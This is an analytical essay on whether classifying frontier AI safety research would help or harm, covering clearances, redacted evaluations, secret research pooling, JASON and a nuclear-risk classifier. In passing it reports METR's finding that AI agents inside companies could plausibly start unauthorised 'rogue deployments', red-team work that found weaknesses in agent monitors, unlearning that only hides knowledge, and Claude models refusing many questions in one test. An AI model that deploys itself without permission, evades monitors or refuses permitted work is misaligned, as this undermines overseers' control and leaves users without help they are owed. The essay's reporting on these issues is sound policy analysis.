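Companies also borrow outsiders' tools. In their first post, Shone and Dunlap used automatic descriptions of Llama's neurons that another group had published in 2024. Part of the main claim about neurons was also in print before either company made it. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons could describe a model's computations as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. inneratom-ai called their work foundational.

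### People who change places

Both neuron results depended on someone who had moved. Cammarata took a question from OpenAI to Goodfire and compared his answer with his own earlier work, which he could do because that work was public. Had it been classified, he would have needed permission even to discuss what he remembered. Jasmine Shone did her research in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which brings in people from outside the company to work on safety for several months. The program would make little sense if fellows spent most of that time waiting for a clearance.

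That wait is long. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported figures from a 2026 meeting between officials and contractors:

| Average days for a new industry clearance | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The group that re-tested Goodfire's result finished in less than a tenth of the time a Secret clearance takes. Clearance times are harder to compare with earlier years because officials used to report only the fastest 90 percent of cases. On that older measure, the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that investigations for the most sensitive jobs shortened from 157 days to 60. But the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer. The GAO,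 which audits the government for Congress, has noted that several intelligence bodies recorded their clearance times inaccurately.

Clearance delays affect the government's own safety work. In September, roughly 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance at CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks, according to its chief (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). AI may shorten the wait. In June, officials claimed it was cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But the decision on whether to grant clearance now takes longer than the investigation, so quicker checks alone would still leave an applicant waiting around four months.

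For many researchers, speed does not matter because they are not American citizens. The best recent evidence on where AI researchers come from is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. It traced more than 10,000 people whose papers had been accepted for 2025 by NeurIPS, the leading conference. Of these, 34 percent worked in the United States. Only 13 percent had taken their first degree there, and 89 percent of that group had stayed. Americans, as defined by first degree, therefore made up about 12 of the 34 percentage points, so around two-thirds of the researchers working in the United States had taken their first degree abroad.

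A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality. Some people with foreign first degrees have since become US citizens and could apply for a clearance, while some with American degrees are foreigners. NeurIPS also covers much more than safety. Figures for students are a closer measure of citizenship, and they are similar to those for NeurIPS. According to EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, 70 percent of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields come from abroad. Myers (2026), in *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States*, found that international students earned more than half of AI-related master's degrees.

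Frontier companies may differ from universities, and there is less evidence about them. In an analysis by *The Economist*, relayed by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Officials worried about espionage would reasonably see that figure as a reason for tighter control, since a single well-placed spy can reveal many secrets, as Klaus Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

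Researchers excluded by a clearance rule could take their expertise to another country. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his clearance in 1950 during a hunt for communists. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found signs that more of the best Chinese AI researchers were choosing to stay in China, though most of those already in the United States remained there. Excluding them from frontier work would give both groups another reason to prefer China.

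### Why secrecy would sweep in safety findings

A government would struggle to avoid these losses by classifying only what makes models more powerful and leaving safety research open, because a single finding is often both. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, see no clear boundary between the two kinds of work. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed as a safety technique. Because people tend to prefer useful answers, it also became one of the methods that turned language models into commercial products.

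The neuron research also bears on both interpretability and model design. Cammarata found that InceptionV1 became legible when he gave it features that engineers had introduced to make networks learn better. Anyone who wanted to build a more legible frontier model would have to ask which features those were and whether a model could have more of them. The answers would be information about how to design a frontier model, and an official would probably regard them that way.

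Goodfire also uses interpretability during training. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), a podcast interview with two Goodfire researchers, describes a method that detects signs of invented facts inside a model and rewards the model for avoiding them. A model that invents fewer facts is safer for a patient who asks it about a drug, and it is also a better commercial product and more useful for intelligence analysis.

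Other safety findings reveal weaknesses. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", a form of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been through unlearning on cybersecurity, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Developers who rely on unlearning need to know this, but it is also useful to anyone who has downloaded such a model and wants the knowledge back. Anthropic published the finding anyway. An official deciding whether to classify it under the Obama administration's order would not have to weigh its benefit to developers.

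Not every finding is mixed in this way. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability research was relatively unproblematic to publish, and that the dangerous cases were mainly in work on how models resist attack. An adversary would learn almost nothing from the Anthropic result about the word "John". A careful official who understood the subject could leave most such work open by judging each paper on its content, but a classification guide that listed "internal mechanisms of frontier models" as Secret would cover the harmless papers too.

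People also disagree about whether helping a rival with safety is a loss. If a Chinese developer adopts a better alignment method, its models may become more useful to the Chinese armed forces, but they may also become less likely to escape human control. People who mainly fear Chinese power will want to keep the method secret, while those who mainly fear an uncontrolled model will want every developer to have it.

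### Three degrees of secrecy

Suppose the government first classified only the weights of frontier models, then also the methods used to train them, and finally all research on frontier AI. Each stage would affect the studies above differently, because they needed different things.

| Work | What it needed | Only weights secret | Training methods also secret | All frontier research secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
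| Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 | An old published design and computers to train it | Survives | Survives, but nobody could publish the same test on a frontier design | Survives as a study of an old model |
| Goodfire's study of Qwen neurons, and the re-test | Downloadable weights and published methods | Survives | Survives | Depends on whether Qwen counts as frontier |
| Anthropic's study of Llama neurons | Downloadable weights and outsiders' neuron descriptions | Survives | Survives | A university could do it, but Anthropic's staff might not be free to publish |
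| Anthropic's study of unlearning | Public models and published training methods | Survives | Old methods only | Old methods on old models |
| Betley's study of GPT-4o | A commercial service for extra training | Survives if the service does | The fault could be published, but not OpenAI's explanation | Lost to people without clearances |

Keeping weights secret would do very little harm to this research. Companies already keep the weights of their best models private, and the published Goodfire and Anthropic studies used models that anyone could download. An American order could not recall Chinese weights already on computers around the world. Weights are also the closest match to the blueprints that the Seitz task force most wanted to protect. The main losses would come later, if American companies could no longer release new open models. American interpretability research would then depend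 even more on what Alibaba and its competitors chose to release.

Secrecy about training methods would harm alignment research much more than interpretability research. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways to train models on human feedback, and two were about unlearning. Those 33 papers, about two-fifths of the total, describe training methods. Another 19 were about interpretability, and many of those could still be published. The sample is old, and a rule limited to frontier models would exempt some of the 33, but the proportions suggest that alignment research would lose more.

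Researchers who could study a finished model but not its training would also lose much of their ability to explain what they saw. If they found that a model has neurons for recognising when somebody is testing it, for example, they could not tell which training data produced those neurons or whether a different training method would have prevented them.

Under full secrecy, university researchers could still study the internals of small or old models. Delaney and colleagues thought academics were well suited to interpretability because they can improve its techniques without the largest models. But they could not find out whether their results hold for the models that matter most. This is already a problem for unpublished designs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed Goodfire's work but regretted that nobody outside the companies knows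 whether it applies to those designs. At present, a company can test its own model and publish the results. Under full secrecy, only cleared staff would know them, and outsiders would keep refining tools that might not work. Similarly, the Manhattan Project's physicists and chemists each had only half the knowledge needed to recognize the danger at Oak Ridge.

The companies would lose too, though more slowly. Anthropic's researchers could still read every open paper. But if academics worked only on models that were years out of date, fewer of their papers would be useful to a frontier laboratory.

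### How much checking would disappear?

Suppose a paper contains an error and each reader independently has probability *p* of spotting it. The probability that all *n* readers miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Readers | Chance that each spots the error | Chance that somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| 200 open readers | 1% | 87% |
| 10 cleared readers of the same kind | 1% | 10% |
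| 10 cleared specialists | 10% | 65% |

If classification only cut the readership from 200 to ten, the error would probably survive. Choosing specialists as the readers would recover much of the loss. About 19 of them would be as likely to catch the error as the original 200, and a secret programme could plausibly clear that many. Defenders of classification can fairly cite the third row. Cleared specialists might also see the raw data and the model, which would make each of them more likely to notice a mistake than an outsider with only the paper.

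The figures are invented, however, and assuming that readers work independently overstates both groups' chances of finding an error. Readers who share training and beliefs tend to miss the same things. If half of all errors were of a kind that nobody in the field would think to question, 200 readers would find an error 43 percent of the time and ten specialists 33 percent, and adding more readers could not raise the rate above 50 percent.

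The history of the neuron suggests that this limit is real. The circuit that Cammarata now says he misread appeared in a widely read paper in 2020. If he is right, the mistake went uncorrected for six years despite open publication, even though by his account nobody ever published a second example. Having many readers did not help while most of them accepted superposition. But because the work was public, he could return to the evidence while at another company, and critics could dispute his new reading within days.

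Shared assumptions are likely to be a worse problem in a small cleared group, because its members may have the same employer and the same teachers. Officials could deliberately choose a varied group, but an official who picks ten specialists will usually pick people with a record in the subject. Judging by their first post, the people who noticed that Goodfire had left the shared expert untouched had no such record on that forum.

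The formula also leaves out what happens after somebody spots the error. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts saw what was wrong with the claim about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but it stayed in the estimate. A cleared critic has to persuade the people who control the document, whereas an outside critic can publish, and anybody with the same model can repeat the test. Open criticism also makes work for developers, who must sort the few good objections from many bad ones.

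The same arithmetic applies to hostile readers. If a paper on a model's safeguards contains a weakness that an attacker could use, and 20 of its readers are looking for one with a 1 percent chance each, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one of them finds it. A government deciding whether to classify the paper on unlearning should consider that risk. The risk is close to zero for the work on the neuron that adds "John", so classifying it would sacrifice as much checking as classifying the unlearning paper but add much less security.

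## Could a secret programme share more safety knowledge than companies share now?

Classification would cut off much outside checking, but AI companies already keep a good deal of their safety evidence to themselves. Any estimate of the loss has to start from what they share now. Secrecy could also help, because safety staff at rival companies might tell each other more inside one secret programme than they do as competitors.

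### What companies publish and withhold

The clearest recent case of withholding concerns how much AI models are speeding up the research that produces the next models. The more they speed it up, the less time people have to test each model before it helps to build another. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, see benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and talk to its researchers. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

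METR could publish that conclusion but not most of the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, unlike readers of the CIA's white paper on Iraq.

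Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

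The public had also received a simpler account than METR did. In its published risk report for August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The Iraq white paper had also left out doubts, but the doubt left out in Anthropic's case was much smaller, and an outsider with access made it public within three months.

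Other redactions have mattered less. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of the removed material affected the conclusions.

But a company can withhold a lot without redacting anything. METR noted in an updated review that Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research relied heavily on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR (2026) thought the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

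No company has to accept this kind of review. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, but any of the four could have left the exercise without the public hearing of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR also admitted that it had held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Safety engineers would probably find those comparisons useful.

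Anthropic has since accepted stricter terms. Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the access its own risk staff have. It gave up any veto over what they publish. It can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other companies may follow. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that six of them signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

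Companies also decide which research papers to publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategic. One source told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked security research.

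Delaney and colleagues counted 80 company papers up to July 2024, and none dealt with controlling a model that might be untrustworthy or with the safety of several models working together. They could not tell whether companies were neglecting these subjects or keeping the results private. They thought companies might leave some results unpublished because they feared helping competitors or foreign governments, or because writing a paper takes effort. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their safety findings they publish.

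### The security case for classification

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that American AI companies were not protecting their model weights or research methods against a determined foreign state. He considered the methods at least as important as the weights, because a rival could use a stolen method in every model it built afterwards. He also thought a secure lead over China would give American developers time to make their models safe, so if he is right, theft harms safety as well as national power.

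Companies probably can't keep out the best-equipped states on their own. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five levels of security and concluded that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach the highest. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* cited a leak involving Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that the company's security was not good enough for dangerous capabilities. Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole one of the organisation's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

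A government can add background investigations, counterintelligence and the threat of long prison sentences to a company's own security. But this is mainly a reason to guard weights and training recipes, which an agency can help a company do without classifying its safety findings. Moving every company's secrets into one programme would also give a well-placed spy more to steal. Security checks can miss such a spy, as they did with Klaus Fuchs, who gave Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union.

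Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The risk of helping malicious actors is hard to dispute for a working method of defeating a safety filter. But companies already withhold such details, so classification would mostly add penalties for leaking them.

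### What rivals could gain by pooling their findings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that collaboration between AI projects would reduce the pressure to hurry and help them share ideas about controlling advanced AI. Collaboration need not be secret, but secrecy could make competitors more willing to accept it. A company might let a rival's engineers see a result if they could not take it back to their own company. Under proposals for a single closed project, such as Ian Hogarth's, researchers who now compete would work in the same facility.

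In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported that a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had done the same at OpenAI and had also found new weaknesses. Engineers in a shared programme could have compared the two companies' monitoring systems directly and perhaps fixed any faults they shared months earlier.

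The METR redactions also support pooling. Anthropic withheld the evidence because it could help other developers, and that reason would no longer apply if those developers worked in the same programme.

Rivals have shared technical knowledge under government programmes before. In December 1941 Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest American tyre companies agreed, under government sponsorship, to share patents and information on synthetic rubber. By 1945 the United States was making it on a huge scale. The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore have long competed over designs while reviewing each other's classified work.

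The rubber companies were short of natural rubber because of the war, and the government paid for the factories. The weapons laboratories have one customer. But if AI companies joined a secret programme as contractors and went on selling their own models, each would still have the same reason to keep its best results out of the shared pool. Pooling therefore depends on ending or suspending competition, which is a much larger step than classifying research.

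### How far antitrust law stands in the way

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Warning a competitor that a training method makes models deceptive does not by itself break this law. The legal risk grows if the warning also reveals an unreleased model's capabilities or release date, because the two companies could use that information to compete less.

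The threat became more concrete in September 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would allow makes their subscriptions less valuable.

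The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object if companies ask Congress or the White House to regulate AI. Their complaint concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of safety findings, but it could still make company lawyers nervous about any meeting between rivals. Amodei had anticipated this problem and wrote in his essay that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, such talks.

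Rival companies have exchanged safety information. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. In one test of whether models invent facts, OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. Companies also pass some warnings to each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

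Antitrust law seems a smaller barrier to sharing than competition between companies. White's letter gives commercial sensitivity as the reason for the redactions and does not mention antitrust. Congress has also provided legal protection that does not require secrecy. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 limits antitrust damages against registered research ventures to actual damages, and the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence.

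### Would the compartment stay wide enough?

A secret programme would share more safety knowledge than companies do now only if it had a single compartment that admitted safety staff from all of them. The more companies publish today, the wider that compartment would have to be.

Suppose that 60 percent of the people who could use a safety finding work at five frontier companies of equal size, and the other 40 percent work elsewhere. A published finding can reach all of them, while an unpublished one reaches only the 12 percent at the company that produced it. If companies publish a share *p* of their findings, the average finding can reach *p* + 0.12 × (1 − *p*) of these people. A secret programme that published nothing could reach 60 percent at most.

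| Share of findings companies publish now | Average reach now | Share of company staff the programme must admit to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 56% | 93% |
| 80% | 82% | Impossible |

The numbers are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. With these assumptions, even a programme that admitted everybody at the five companies would share less safety knowledge than the companies do now if the companies already published more than about 55 percent of their findings. A programme would do better than the table suggests if it published some of its work, or if its members learned mainly the most important findings and those are the ones companies now withhold.

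The answer could depend on citizenship. If company staff resembled the US-based AI researchers the Carnegie Endowment traced, and nobody with a foreign first degree could get a clearance, the programme would admit only about a third of staff and fall short even in the first row. Some people with foreign first degrees are citizens, so the true figure could be considerably higher, but the programme would still need exceptions for foreigners to admit nearly everybody.

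University researchers, smaller developers and most of the staff of London-based Apollo Research would probably remain outside a secret programme. Chinese developers certainly would, even though the Chinese models that Americans download may have the same faults.

Some secret groups have stayed fairly open internally. The weekly colloquium at Los Alamos is the best example, but Groves accepted it only reluctantly. Gross's patent study is also mildly encouraging, because he detected no harm from secrecy among government contractors, who could share their inventions with permission.

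Wide access to secrets can be lost after a leak. The State Department took its cables off a widely shared network after Chelsea Manning's. Special access programs have to keep the number of people with access reasonably small, so a compartment open to every safety engineer in the industry would fit badly with the existing rules. Officials could mark findings Secret without compartmenting them, but someone would still have to decide that an OpenAI engineer needed to know about a fault in a Google model.

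A secret programme would probably restrict findings about weaknesses most tightly. The Energy Department puts information on how somebody might set off a nuclear weapon without authorisation in a separate category, Sigma 14, and allows fewer people to see it than most other weapons data. That is sensible for a bomb, but the equivalent in AI would be a way around a model's safeguards, which engineers at other companies would need to know about to check their own models for it.

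### Company secrets and state secrets

Companies and governments both withhold safety information, but people can get out of a company's secrecy more easily.

| | Company secrecy | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Usually dismissal or a lawsuit; up to 10 years in prison for stealing trade secrets, or 15 if the theft benefits a foreign government | Loss of clearance and job; up to 10 years in prison for many unauthorised disclosures, and life or death for some espionage |
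| Duration | Until the company publishes or others discover the secret | Often 10 or 25 years, with extensions; a leak does not end it |
| Staff who leave | May join a rival and use their general skills, but not take trade secrets | Remain bound for life, and must submit related writing for review |
| Who can reverse it | The company, on any day | An authorised official, usually in the agency that classified the information |

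Staff can carry much more knowledge between companies than they could out of a secret programme. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. An engineer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic cannot bring documents, but she knows which approaches failed and will probably avoid suggesting them. If those failures were classified, she could discuss them only with people who had clearance and a need to know.

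Trade secret law also does not protect a secret from someone who discovers it independently. If a university group studying a public model finds a fault that the company has kept secret, the company cannot stop the group from publishing it. If the government has classified the fault, it cannot easily silence the group either, but cleared researchers at the company could not confirm that the group was right.

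Company secrecy can still be harsh. OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It released former employees from those terms in May 2024, about a week after the press reported them. A cleared employee who thinks a classification marking is unjustified can challenge it formally, but must keep the secret in the meantime and cannot ask a journalist for help.

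## Could security clearances bring outside researchers in?

A cleared channel gives selected outsiders clearances so that they can review secret work while keeping their jobs at universities or companies. American defence and nuclear agencies have used such channels since the 1950s. Some outsiders influenced important decisions, but their access always depended on the agencies they advised.

### JASON

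HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* describes JASON as a group of about 70 scholars who advise the US government on technical questions, many of them secret. Most of the members are university professors. *JASON past, present and future* (2017), an article in *Nature*, traces the group to about 20 atomic physicists who founded it in January 1960. JASON still chooses its own members, whereas the Pentagon picks its other scientific advisers, often from the defence industry.

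JASON's members do most of their work in the summer. They have clearances, and a contractor provides secure rooms and computers. Agencies commission most of the studies and supply the secret data, though members can also pursue their own ideas. About half of the reports are unclassified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*.

The group's best-known success concerned nuclear testing. In 1995 the Clinton administration was deciding whether to seek a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and the Pentagon wanted an exception for small ones. A JASON team that included experienced weapons designers concluded that small tests would add little to confidence in the existing weapons. It published an unclassified summary in August, and Clinton endorsed a complete ban the same month. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract*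 (2019) cites a book that counts the treaty among the decisions in which JASON played a major part. But JASON was not the only influence, because the directors of the weapons laboratories had also assured Clinton that they could manage without tests.

An earlier JASON report, which Dyson, Gomer and colleagues finished in 1967, had no such public summary. They studied the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam and found that the weapons would achieve little and might provoke similar attacks on American bases. The government kept the report secret until 2003, so outside strategists could not check or use its argument before then.

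JASON has lost sponsors because of its independence. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, dropped the group after it refused to admit members DARPA had chosen, and another Pentagon office took it on. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that in March 2019 the Pentagon cancelled the search for a new contract two days before the old one expired. Officials said they no longer needed the group's advice, according to WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American nuclear weapons, was trying to commission two JASON studies at the time and moved to take over the contract.

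Congress then told the Pentagon to keep consulting JASON. The Pentagon requested no money for it, so the House added $3 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020). The group was still working in 2026. Its management contract was due to expire that August, but HigherGov (2026) lists a support order worth up to $7.0 million that runs until February 2027.

### The Defense Science Board

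The Defense Science Board, whose 1970 task force had urged the Pentagon to classify far less research, was a more official body. The Pentagon set it up in 1956, appointed its members and chose most of the questions its task forces studied. Members with clearances could see the secret material a study required, and the Pentagon decided which reports to release.

The board could influence policy when officials wanted its advice. In 1976 a task force under Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, recommended that export controls focus more on design and manufacturing know-how and less on finished products. Three years later Congress ordered the Pentagon to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies, an idea that came largely from Bucy's report. Because the report was public, exporters and members of Congress could argue about it before the law changed.

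In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, merged the board with the newer Defense Innovation Board. The War Department (2026) said it wanted to move away from "indecisive overlapping groups". The new board met for three days in May, and the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) lists the whole meeting as closed to the public. The Defense Innovation Board had proposed ethical principles for military AI, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention those principles, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026).

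### Access permits for the nuclear industry

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the nuclear programme after the war, admitted far more people. From 1955, companies and universities could apply for permits to see Restricted Data that was useful for civilian nuclear power. Each employee who saw the data still needed a clearance, but the applicant did not have to be working for the government. The need-to-know rules for ordinary secrets make no such provision for a company that wants information for its own business.

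*Pitts v. United States*, a 1959 Ninth Circuit decision, describes one application. In August 1955 the electronics company Litton wanted one of its scientists to work in the Commission's facilities, so that it would have a head start if the government later declassified what he had learned. North Carolina State College also obtained a permit, for which it had to file Form 378 in triplicate. The rules in the eCFR still require this.

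Permit holders could use what they learned to plan reactors but could not publish it. According to an Atomic Energy Commission manual, a permit also did not authorise them to pass the data to the armed forces or to the Defense Department's staff and contractors, even those with clearances.

The permits helped companies make their own decisions, but gave nobody a right to contest the Commission's decisions. Even the Commission's official safety advisers had little power. In June 1956 they wrote that they had too little information to be sure that a reactor planned for a site near Detroit would be safe. The Commission approved construction two months later and declined to publish their letter. The letter became known because a dissenting commissioner had told Congress about it. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

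### Government testing of AI models

In May 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that support testing in classified environments. The centre is part of NIST, the federal standards agency, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply models with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do.

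Experts from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, which focuses on national security risks. A nuclear or cyber specialist in one agency can test a model alongside staff from another, which would have been difficult before 9/11. But the taskforce is an interagency group, so it does not give independent researchers access.

A few outsiders do help design tests. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, worked with the centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models were right about half the time on average, and the best about 67 percent of the time. They usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale published the findings but kept the test data private so that developers could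 not train on it. The findings contained most of what other researchers needed to know, so this protected the test while keeping much less from them than classifying everything would have.

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers. The centre still published some work. On 23 July it and Britain's AI Security Institute released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a Chinese model. In November it asked for public comments on draft methods for measuring how much AI helps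 people do dangerous things, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An outside researcher could not learn from either document what testers had found in an unreleased American model.

The NSA's classified tests have no outside reviewers. The agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026). Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that companies could not "see or contest" the benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026).

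In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposed bringing in assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. This could start quickly and would probably catch some technical errors. But the centres depend on the Defense Department for much of their work, and officials would still make the final decision.

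Britain's AI Security Institute works more closely with British intelligence services than its public reports might suggest. In April the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Anthropic's Mythos model through the Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Little is publicly known about how the Institute handles classified material. It has one advantage in recruiting, because the usual British clearance for secret work normally requires several years' residence but not citizenship.

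### A nuclear safeguard made from secret knowledge

Anthropic and the NNSA have shown how classified knowledge can produce a safeguard that works outside classified settings. To stop its model from helping people build nuclear weapons, an AI company has to recognise dangerous questions, but the government can't tell the company everything that makes a question dangerous.

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After about a year of testing, the two organisations started building a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they did it:

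- NNSA staff used what they had learned to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic.
- Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
- Using examples from the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test conversations, which spared it from handing over its users' real ones.
- The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the test.

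Anthropic therefore received the warning signs and the verdicts, but not all the secrets behind them. The Army had similarly wanted to give the chemists at Oak Ridge rules without reasons, and the method has the same weakness here. If somebody asks a new kind of dangerous question, Anthropic's engineers may not understand the physics well enough to notice that the list of warning signs doesn't cover it, so they need the NNSA to keep testing.

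In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right. Since there were no false alarms, the wrong labels, 3.8 percent of the total, must all have been harmful conversations that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2 percent of the harmful conversations, so about 73 percent of the conversations in the test were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2).

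FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts. If there were 300, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier with an actual false-alarm rate of almost 4 percent would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of those 80. If people had 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 were harmful, the classifier would catch about 95 of the harmful ones, but at that rate it could also flag roughly 3,700 harmless ones.

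The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

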